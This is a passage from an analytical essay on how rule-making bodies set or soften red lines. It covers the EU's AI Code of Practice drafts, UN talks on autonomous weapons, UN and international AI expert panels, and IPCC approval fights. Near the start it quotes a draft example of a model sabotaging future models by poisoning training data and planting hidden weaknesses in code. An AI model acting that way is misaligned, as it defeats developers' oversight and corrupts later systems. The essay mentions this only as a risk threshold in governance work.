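The March draft dropped the comparable scale. The chairs wrote that it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define levels in different ways. They also required companies to define unacceptable levels only for the four selected risks, because participants had said such levels might not suit the others. Companies still had to align their criteria with widely recognised best practice or with the AI Office's guidance, if there was any.

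Two examples in the March draft show what such a level could look like. In the first, a model can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at or below the cost of human experts. This is a threshold, because a company would need very strong security before its model reached that level. In the second, a model sabotages the development of future models by poisoning their training data and inserting hidden weaknesses into code. The chairs labelled this a level that a model "should not" reach, which is as close as the drafts come to a red line on behaviour. They said they did not endorse the content of either example.

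The final measure on acceptable risk contains neither example and no longer refers to an "unacceptable" level. For each of the four compulsory risks, a provider must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The provider must then explain how it uses these levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin.

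This makes the limit easier to move. Suppose a company has defined three levels of cyber capability and its new model reaches the third. The company can add a fourth level and argue that the third is acceptable with better safeguards. It would have to justify this to the AI Office, but the code sets no level that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. Two companies with equally capable models could also reach opposite conclusions, and without a common scale, outsiders would find it harder to tell which is more lenient.

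The rule on what companies must do after assessing a model's risks became stricter, though. Under the March draft, companies promised to use their assessment "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed. If the risk was unacceptable, they had to reduce it, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and for a model already on sale they could "otherwise address" the risk. Under the July text, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is a prohibition, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. Its weakness, as with the 2024 Seoul commitments, is that each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

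Outsiders may find it hard to see where a company has drawn its red line. In December the chairs wanted companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with some parts blacked out. From March on, companies had to publish them only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and under the final version a summary is enough. But the AI Office receives the full framework within five business days after the company confirms it.

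### Complaints that the code was too weak, and too strict

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, criticized the drafting process in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation it carried out with the German group LobbyControl. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes their finding that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the firms that the two groups say had privileged access. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process and shared the concerns, reports in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that the investigation drew on lobby papers and interviews with insiders.

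In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines misconduct by EU institutions. The complaint alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). If the complaint was right, the chairs' independence was not enough to keep commercial interests out of the work.

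The chairs' own account confirms that the separate workshops took place, but it is harder to show that they changed the text. The chairs attributed many edits to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders. The timing partly fits the campaigners' account. After the December draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive" rules, and in the next draft the chairs dropped the common scale, numerical targets and a fixed six-month cycle for repeating tests. But they gave separate reasons for some of these changes. For example, they said they removed several numerical targets because companies could meet them without making anything safer.

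Civil society groups focused on fundamental rights. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), participants warned that a provider could refuse to tell companies building on its model about any optional risk it had not selected. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of three of the four working groups, wrote that the March draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

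Members of the European Parliament, including lead negotiators of the Act, also objected. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text that the co-legislators agreed", which they called undemocratic (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). Their complaint carries particular weight because they had helped write the law the chairs were interpreting, although a court would look first at what the law says. The protests may have had some effect, since the July text gave rights a firmer place than the March draft had.

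Industry groups thought the code went too far. On the day it came out, the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". The US government had also written to the Commission to object. Companies pressed for a delay in enforcing the Act, but the Commission refused at the time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

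A lobby has reason to complain about any rule it hopes to soften further, so complaints from both sides do not show that the code was balanced. The companies did not all want the same thing either. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected in its *EU AI Act* to the choice of compulsory risks and wanted to be able to focus on "more immediate concerns".

The chairs of the safety chapter defended their work in a statement published with the final text. They wrote that they had faced legal constraints and "difficult trade-offs", but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They had drafted it for only about 5 to 15 providers, and feared that the Act's threshold of computing power would soon extend it to hundreds of models it was never meant to cover.

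### Signatures and enforcement

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon and IBM also signed. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which limits dangerous models, and objected to the copyright rules. It therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

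The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules in the first year. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules become enforceable one year after taking effect for new models and two years after for existing ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, these powers begin in August 2027.

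Officials enforce the Act, not the code, and the chairs wrote in their drafts that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore reject a level of risk that a signatory had declared acceptable. In the four months to early December 2026, it completed no case that showed whether it would. Until it completes one, the limit on a signatory is in practice largely the one in its own framework.

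### Did independent chairs make a difference?

Meta's refusal to sign the code is the clearest sign that the chairs had the final say over its text. If the code had required consensus, Meta could have held out for changes. Instead, the chairs published it without Meta's agreement, and Meta remained subject to the AI Act. In the last round of drafting, the chairs also made the rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks stricter, while industry was still complaining about the burden.

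The chairs also published reasons for the changes in each draft, whereas the Commission's 2018 expert group had reported only that its members disagreed. Because the chairs explained why they had moved discrimination, CDT could respond directly to their interpretation of the law.

Discrimination was dropped from the compulsory list even though no one had a veto. The chairs were open to persuasion, had to stay within the Act's definition of systemic risk, and needed companies to sign. Any of these could explain the change, and the drafts don't show which mattered most. In a consensus group, supporters might have kept discrimination on the list by refusing to agree to its removal, because it was already in the text.

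The two European processes differed in their legal setting as well as their decision rule. The expert group wrote voluntary guidelines when no AI law existed, while the chairs were filling in the details of the binding AI Act. Much of the code's firmness may come from the Act. The chairs' independence probably explains why no single company could hold up the text, but they still let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

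## Do AI bodies without company votes set stricter limits?

If company members are what weakens red lines, bodies where companies have no vote should keep more of them. The longest-running test is the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where only states decide. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the main military powers, decide by consensus. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without adopting a binding rule.

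Governments are not neutral either. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without a human. A defence ministry that has paid for such a weapon has much the same reason to resist a ban as a company with a product to sell, and manufacturers can lobby the ministry at home. The talks can therefore show whether bans weaken when no company has a vote. They can't show what a disinterested group would do, though panels of independent experts come closer to that.

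### The prohibitions in the working text

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let the experts write prohibitions without anyone agreeing that the result would be a treaty. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, supplied a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks.

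The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under this text, states must not use such a weapon if it causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. They also must not use one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as those laws require, or aim one at civilians. They "shall refrain from manufacturing", acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except the few they need for training and developing countermeasures.

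The text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for all other autonomous weapons and lists measures states should take. For example, they should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, and make sure someone can switch it off in time.

The prohibitions are worded as red lines, and one applies "in all circumstances", but the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and the use of indiscriminate weapons, whether or not a computer chooses the target. A ban on using weapons that cannot be used lawfully is nearly as circular as the EU expert group's phrase about scoring "in deviation of Fundamental Rights". It might still help by establishing that states cannot claim autonomous weapons are exempt from existing law.

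The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted stricter rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the 1997 mine-ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, the wounded, or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

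The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These targets remain military, whereas a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying troops may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon strikes.

Both proposals would be easier to apply than a ban on unlawful weapons, because they depend on what the weapon targets rather than on a legal judgement about each attack. They would also rule out some uses that an army could justify, such as an automatic gun guarding an empty stretch of fence. Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance, since a software update could add people to a weapon's list of targets.

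At a meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate expected autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian advantages and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. India's delegate was willing to keep working on the text but warned against stigmatising new technologies.

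### What the experts removed in 2026

The December text includes, under its heading, the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Being in the draft therefore gave a clause none of the usual protection. Any state could reopen any sentence until the last day, and each sentence would still be left out by default.

| Subject | Working text of December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
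|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" from it | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Permitted targets | Only "military objects", within a defined perimeter | The ICRC reported in August that the draft no longer limited targets to those military by nature |
| Weapons that alter their own mission settings | No significant changes without human intervention | Missing from the final report, according to France |
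| Legal review of modified weapons | States should review changes with a significant effect | Missing, according to France; the United States wanted more time |
| Weapons that target people | No clause | No clause, despite the ICRC's proposal |

The first of these changes is unusually well documented because the chair explained it in public. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch tells the delegates that some of them could not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Changing it to "should" would have satisfied them but risked turning existing obligations into advice. So the chair deleted the paragraph and said it might return in future negotiations. Deleting a paragraph usually weakens a text more than softening its wording, but here it may have done less harm, because states could have cited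 "should" to argue that existing law was only advisory.

Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it. Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum it could work with and warned that further cuts could make the whole package fail. South Korea was ready to accept the draft as it stood. Supporters of stricter rules thus treated the draft as the least they would accept, while others still had a day and a half to object.

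In den Bosch moved the most disputed paragraphs, on human judgement and control, to an informal meeting that evening. The UN's disarmament office lists no formal session for the following morning either (UNODA, 2026). The experts adopted their report by consensus that day, 4 September. A week later, Austria's delegate said that "important paragraphs" had gone and that "a few delegations" had introduced many changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute". Panama regretted the absence of practical guidance on how to apply human control, which the ICRC had asked the states to keep.

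In Krick's account of consensus, late objections meet with contempt, so we would expect most losses to come in the early drafts. In these talks, however, the limit on targets was still in the December 2025 text and disappeared only in the final year, and the changes Austria complained about came in the last week of a three-year process. This may be because the objectors were diplomats, who answer to a ministry at home and can blame its instructions, while members of an expert committee have to face their colleagues. Waiting until the end also leaves the other side little time to reply.

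Austria did not name the delegations. The United States is an obvious candidate. It told the September meeting that the group had needed more time on how existing law applies and on the review of modified weapons, two of the subjects with gaps. But it praised other parts of the text, including the definition of an autonomous weapon, and several states may have wanted the same cuts. By Automated Decision Research's count, 13 of the 26 most active countries at the March session supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had declared no position.

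Critics and supporters of the result agree that the text was weakened. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the advocacy group Article 36 had predicted that states' use of the consensus procedure would weaken the chair's first draft, and that agreement on it was unlikely. The experts eventually agreed on a reduced, non-binding text.

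### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate expired in 2026, so the parties had to decide what to do with the text at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the two main proposals. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also ending in a draft protocol. A protocol would be binding, so both proposals would have answered the question the 2023 mandate left open.

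The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished. By the end of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

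Switzerland, which presided over the conference, defended the result. Its foreign ministry called the mandate to begin drafting "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to Jurist, the Swiss also pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots complained that the diluted mandate would delay a ban on weapons that target people. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again argued for that ban.

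In September, Switzerland's delegate told the preparatory meeting that merely extending the old mandate, or holding more discussion of the same kind, would not be enough. The new mandate narrowly meets that standard. The experts now have to write an instrument and not just its elements, which goes further than the open-ended discussions that the United States and Russia preferred, according to Løvold. But the parties will have to settle the instrument's legal force by consensus in 2028 or later, and the states that refused a treaty in 2026 can refuse again. The Swiss are probably right that nothing better was available, though critics object to the consensus rule for that same reason.

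Supporters of a treaty also had a veto, but none used it, even though Stop Killer Robots had urged states in October to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". A veto would have ended the talks with no mandate at all. Like the campaigner in the number-line example, the supporters would have found that outcome harder to accept than the United States and Russia would.

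The supporters' one threat was that willing states could write a treaty elsewhere if the talks in Geneva collapsed, as others had done with landmines. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, and India and South Korea warned against fragmentation. The opponents may have agreed to any drafting at all because they feared being left out. Panama had also mentioned Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can require a conference to consider a new protocol. By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, which was already a majority, but the conference would still be subject to the custom of deciding by consensus.

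### The same question under majority rule

Almost all of the 128 parties also sit in the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members and can decide by majority. On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the Review Conference, the Assembly's committee on disarmament voted on a resolution calling on the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

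Within a month, nearly the same governments took up the same question under two different decision rules, which is rare. Five opponents lost by more than thirty to one under the first rule, but a small group that included two of them blocked a treaty mandate under the second. No company had a vote in either place, so company votes cannot explain the difference.

The vote in New York is weaker evidence than the count suggests, however. The resolution left open whether the "instrument" should be binding, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could support it. This may partly explain why 163 states voted for it when Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 that supported a binding text or were open to one. Vague wording helps to build large majorities as well as consensus. The resolution also committed its supporters to nothing, because the Assembly cannot oblige states to negotiate, and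 it sent the matter back to the forum where the opponents had a veto.

The ICRC recalls that 164 states had already supported an earlier resolution on these weapons, which Austria tabled in 2023, when the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General were calling for a treaty by 2026. Three years of overwhelming votes did not persuade the opponents. The Assembly has never voted on the ICRC's wording for a ban on targeting people, so nobody knows whether a majority would adopt it.

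### Expert panels that do not recommend bans

The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI do not represent governments. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Four of the 40 work for large US technology companies. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure alone does not bar them from discussing an employer's product.

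This panel has no power to propose a ban, so company influence could not stop it from proposing one. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording familiar from the UN's climate panel, and limited them to non-military uses, which rules out autonomous weapons. In its first texts, from July and September 2026, the panel could tell governments what harm a use of AI does, but its mandate did not allow it to tell them to forbid that use.

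The restriction still allows findings that support a ban. The panel could report that no known safeguard stops a certain kind of system from helping to make a biological weapon, or that emotion recognition does not work as its sellers claim, and legislators could infer the case for a ban themselves. Disputes over a prohibition may then become disputes over how confidently to state such a finding, and readers would find a softened finding much harder to notice than a deleted clause.

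The International AI Safety Report 2026 is similarly limited because it makes no specific policy recommendations, and so doesn't list uses that governments should forbid. More than 100 independent experts contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel. Governments and companies could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say. Where researchers disagree, for instance about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, the report describes the disagreement without trying to settle it.

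Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, signed the 2024 scientists' statement on red lines and later the Global Call for AI Red Lines. He also sits on the UN's scientific panel with Maria Ressa, who announced the Global Call. Both have asked for prohibitions under their own names while serving on bodies that do not propose any. In their cases, the difference comes from the bodies' mandates rather than their own opinions. Most of their colleagues have signed no such statement, and some may welcome a mandate that lets them avoid the argument.

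### An ethics group that was free to propose bans

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission. Its members are independent experts in fields such as law, philosophy and the natural sciences, and they do not represent companies or governments. Both this group and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, with which it issued a joint statement in November 2026, can make recommendations, so either can propose a prohibition. If the ethics group does not agree unanimously on an opinion, it has to include the dissenting view, so one member cannot block the opinion.

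In March 2018 the ethics group published a statement on AI and robotics that set out nine principles, including human dignity, responsibility and democracy. The group wanted humans to remain in control of weapons, and it wanted legal limits on leading people to believe they are dealing with a person rather than an algorithm. The statement did not list uses of AI that the EU should forbid.

Later that year, two members of the Commission's expert group on AI, one of them from a company, drew up such a list, although the group then dropped it. The expert group, with its industry members, thus came closer to naming forbidden uses, at least in an early draft, than the ethics group, which had no industry members. The ethics group had a different task, since its short statement mainly called for a wider public debate on a common framework. Still, it could have added three or four prohibitions without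 a company voting against or vetoing them. Its members seem to have thought that principles were the right place to start.

### Veto, mandate or the members' own views

In these bodies, it is easier than in groups with company members to tell whether a veto, a limited mandate or the members' own choice explains the lack of bans. In the weapons talks, the veto explains why there is no mandate to negotiate a treaty, because when nearly the same states could vote, a large majority called for negotiations. The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report propose no bans, and their mandates are enough to explain this. The ethics group had neither a veto nor a limited mandate, and it still chose principles over bans.

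The explanations also overlap. A veto changes the outcome only if a member wants to use it, and the American and Russian governments wanted to keep their options open. Mandates, too, reflect the views of those who set them. The states that created the UN panel decided in advance that scientists should not tell them what to prohibit, and governments with military AI programmes had reason to want weapons left out. Such a mandate can protect a government from an unwelcome ban more thoroughly than a veto, because the proposal never reaches a draft and no one has to oppose it openly.

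Company votes may still have weakened the bans in the American facial recognition talks and the EU's expert group, even though bans can weaken without them. But the weapons talks suggest that excluding companies would not be enough if the remaining members can block a ban that would bind them. A state with an autonomous weapons programme is in that position, as is a company that sells facial recognition.

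The history of the CCW supports this reading. Its parties adopted the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, also by consensus. Few armies depended on those weapons, so the states that could have blocked the ban had little to lose by accepting it. By contrast, armies are already using autonomous weapons, and several of the governments that must agree to any limit on them are paying for more.

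## How does the climate panel treat the question of what is dangerous?

Governments that can block a ban can also block a statement of the evidence for one. The longest public record of this comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. In the 1992 UN climate convention, states promised to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference" with the climate, but they did not say how much warming would be dangerous. Giving a number would have come close to setting a red line. The panel has never proposed a number, though its authors have sometimes shown where danger might begin, and governments have sometimes taken that out.

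### Who controls which part of a report

Governments agree on a report's outline, and scientists then write the chapters. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Under IPCC procedures (2013), the panel later publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but they only "accept" the chapters. Acceptance means that governments consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not discussed each line with the scientists (IPCC, 2024).

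Authors attend the approval session but have no vote. They can refuse a sentence that the chapters do not support, because the summary has to be consistent with the chapters. In Brussels in 2007, France, Peru and Pakistan wanted the summary to mention floods from bursting glacial lakes. The authors answered that there was no evidence for this in the literature, and the summary did not mention the floods. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service whose writers sit in on the sessions, describes the exchange in its *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007* (2007).

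Authors have much less power to keep a sentence in the summary that the chapters do support. Chris Field, who co-chaired one of the panel's three working groups, said that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out (Ritter, 2014, *UN climate report balances science and politics*).

The panel's rules do not strictly require unanimity. Under its tenth principle, reproduced in EPA (2016), governments must use their best endeavours to reach consensus on a report. If they judge consensus impossible, they must explain the differing views and record them on request. Chapter authors should likewise identify competing views that have significant scientific support, and IPCC (2024) requires review editors to ensure that an annex describes any significant differences that remain. In principle, governments could approve a disputed sentence and note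 who objected, but in the disputes described below they mostly reworded or deleted it.

When governments cut material from the summary, it stays in the chapters, because the lead authors are responsible for them and nobody could negotiate thousands of pages line by line. Approval can still lead to small changes in the chapters. After a session in Berlin in 2014, the co-chairs submitted a list of edits, the IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2014), to make the chapters consistent with the approved summary. But a chapter can keep a finding that the summary omits, because the omission alone does not make the two inconsistent.

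### The burning embers

One chapter of the panel's 2001 report identified five "reasons for concern": threats to unique systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total economic damage, and large abrupt changes. A diagram showed each as a column that turned from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose, and it became known as the burning embers. It did not mark a dangerous level of warming, so that readers could decide that for themselves.

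*Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015) reconstructs the diagram's history from interviews and documents. Mahony's earlier doctoral thesis also covers that history, drawing on 13 interviews with scientists. The team that drew the diagram began with a single threshold of harm across all the columns, then gave each column its own. They dropped green because people read it as "no risk", and deliberately blurred the colours because they could not say "1.9 degrees good, 2.1 degrees bad". One economist recalled that the team, exhausted by arguing, ended up with more red than it had agreed on. The later complaint that the diagram was subjective therefore had some basis.

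Government reviewers criticised the 2001 draft for opposite reasons. A US reviewer considered the evidence on impacts too speculative to inform policy, while a German reviewer feared that the colours made serious harm look too distant, given that coral reefs were already bleaching.

For the 2007 report, a small group of authors decided over dinner to update the diagram. They were too late to put the new version in their chapter, so they offered it only for the summary. In Brussels, Germany, Austria and Spain had asked for such a diagram, and Italy supported it. Switzerland found it too vague. The United States wanted time to consider it and suggested saving it for a later volume. The next day the delegates agreed to leave it out of the summary.

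Stephen Schneider, who had helped lead the chapter, blamed officials from the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which all produce or depend on fossil fuels. Schneider had a stake in the diagram, but he also conceded that some scientists from other countries had thought it too subjective. The opponents also had a sound procedural point, because a summary is supposed to summarise the chapters and this version of the diagram was not in them.

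The rest of the meeting makes political motives more plausible. The draft said the assessment could help decision makers identify levels of warming that might amount to "dangerous anthropogenic interference". The United States and Saudi Arabia wanted the phrase removed. Russia, along with Belgium, Austria and Britain, defended it, so the four countries Schneider named did not always act together. The delegates settled on a British proposal that dropped the reference to a dangerous level of warming and said instead that the assessment could help decision makers respond appropriately to "the risks of climate change".

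China, supported by Saudi Arabia, also objected to the authors' "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems. The authors formally protested and asked for a footnote stating their own view if the delegates removed "very". The delegates declined to apply the rule for recording dissent to the authors, and the final text has neither a confidence level nor a footnote.

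Yet one objection in Brussels improved the text. The scientists' draft summary referred to Himalayan glaciers disappearing. India, which had a national interest in the wording, wanted "recede", and the United States pointed to an apparent inconsistency in the chapter about when the glaciers would vanish. The delegates chose "recede". The chapter still claimed that the glaciers could be gone by 2035, and in January 2010 the panel had to admit that this was wrong.

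Joel Smith and colleagues, several of whom had co-written the original chapter, published the updated embers in a scientific journal in 2009. The red now began at lower temperatures than in 2001. Governments let the diagram back into the summary in March 2014, with purple added for "very high risk". They were willing to show danger increasing with temperature but not to mark a threshold. In a blog post on that session, Mahony (signing as Martin, 2014) reported that delegates argued over whether to mark policy targets such as 1.5°C and 2°C on the diagram, until Britain proposed removing all the dotted lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral".

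Researchers have since responded to the charge of subjectivity by trying to make the judgements behind the colours more transparent and robust (Zommers, Marbaix, Fischlin et al., 2020, *Burning embers*). This should help with honest doubts about the method, but less with a government that dislikes the result.

### Berlin, April 2014

Just over a week after the embers returned, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary on how to cut emissions. The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the authors argued that income was the most important determinant of emissions they had assessed, and that four groups best showed the differences between countries.

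UN climate negotiators had long divided countries into just two groups, developed and developing, and placed most duties on the first. The United States and other rich countries wanted to end that division so that large emerging economies would have to do more than poor ones. Ritter reports that developing countries worried this was a way for rich countries to avoid their own responsibilities. A graph grouping countries by income would have given one side in that negotiation an official source to cite.

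The opponents also criticized the method. In a statement quoted by Third World Resurgence, Saudi Arabia objected that countries move between income groups over time, so fixing each country in one group can distort the trend. The authors replied that the alternatives would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

A smaller group of delegates discussed the matter for three days. On the last day the authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on method, but several countries still refused. The delegates then deleted four figures, two paragraphs and part of a third. Some wanted at least to keep references to the chapters that contained the deleted material, but China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, so the delegates removed the references too. Germany asked unsuccessfully to restore a sentence saying that ten countries produced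 about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

Governments that won these deletions could do very little about the chapters. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) lists twelve countries that registered reservations about the underlying report. The IPCC's official record lists those twelve and Sudan. Their reservations did not change the chapters, which still include the income groups. But few people read a 16-chapter report, and the summary is its most visible part, as the Center for American Progress noted after comparing the summary with a leaked draft.

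At the same meeting, delegates kept a number that mattered more for limiting warming. The draft said that keeping warming below 2°C would probably require global emissions to fall by 40 to 70% between 2010 and 2050. Saudi Arabia and several other developing countries called this prescriptive and wanted it removed. The delegates agreed to keep the original range after the authors added figures for less ambitious scenarios. On income groups, they found no addition that the objectors would accept.

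Three months later, the journal *Science* published three commentaries by report authors and asked whether the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair in Berlin, answered no in PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), but he regretted the loss of material on past climate policies. He thought the panel had to find a way to get such assessments past governments or become less relevant. In their commentary, Edenhofer and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The comparison fits Berlin poorly, because policymakers there were arguing about what the summary should say.

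Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) focused on that difficulty in *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation*. Sorting countries by income is a scientific choice, but it also affects who appears responsible. Energy Daily reported their recommendation under the title *IPCC must consider alternate policy views* (2014). If they are right, Berlin was only partly a case of governments suppressing facts, since nobody disputed what any country had emitted.

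### Why the panel leaves the limit to politicians

Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, said in 2003 that it was "for others to determine what constitutes dangerous levels of interference". Scientists can estimate how many coral reefs will die at 2°C of warming, but they cannot determine by measurement whether saving the reefs is worth the cost, or how to weigh flooded islands against slower growth in poor countries. The panel's mandate is also to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so if it declared a danger level, critics could accuse scientists of setting policy.

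The 2007 chapter tries to respect this boundary. It lists seven criteria for deciding which vulnerabilities are most serious, but leaves one of them, the importance of the system at risk, for decision makers to apply. Finland and China praised the chapter for stating that science alone could not define danger. A US reviewer still thought it strayed into policy and wanted it deleted unless it was significantly rewritten.

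One graph in the draft chapter showed the chance of exceeding 2°C, which the authors labelled as the European Union's threshold for dangerous interference. Australia objected that the EU's endorsement was a political judgement. The threshold became acceptable in a scientific report after the authors removed the reference to danger. They kept the line where it was and renamed it a "representative threshold of 1.4°C", measured from 1990 instead of from pre-industrial times.

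The 2°C limit was a political decision, made with advice from scientists. Mahony traces it in part to a "traffic lights" diagram that Dutch scientists prepared in the late 1980s and to the German government's advisory council on global environmental change. The EU adopted the limit in 1996 and reaffirmed it in 2005. The parties to the climate convention adopted it at Cancún in 2010 over the formal objection of Bolivia, which considered it too weak. They also agreed to review whether it was strict enough, because small island states wanted 1.5°C.

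For that review, government delegates questioned scientists in meetings between 2013 and 2015. The convention's secretariat reported on the June 2014 meeting (UNFCCC, 2014). The final report on the meetings, in 2015, warned against treating 2°C as a safe level and recommended seeing it as a defence line, with less warming preferable. That December, in the Paris Agreement, states promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. They then asked the IPCC to study the 1.5°C limit, which it did in 2018.

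Nearly every government adopted a limit even though the panel declined to define danger. The panel's refusal may even have helped, since no government could complain that scientists had decided for it. The small island states, which had the most to lose, had to press for the limit themselves. The result is a shared goal with no penalty for missing it, which is much weaker than a ban that a court can enforce.

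### Is the panel too cautious?

If governments can only remove findings, the summaries are likely to err towards understatement. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that the search for consensus leads the panel to play down important uncertainties. Their main example was sea level. In its 2007 report, the panel projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century, but it left out any future speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists did not agree on how to model it. A reader could easily mistake 0.59 metres for the worst case. In 2013 the panel raised the top of its likely range to 0.98 metres.

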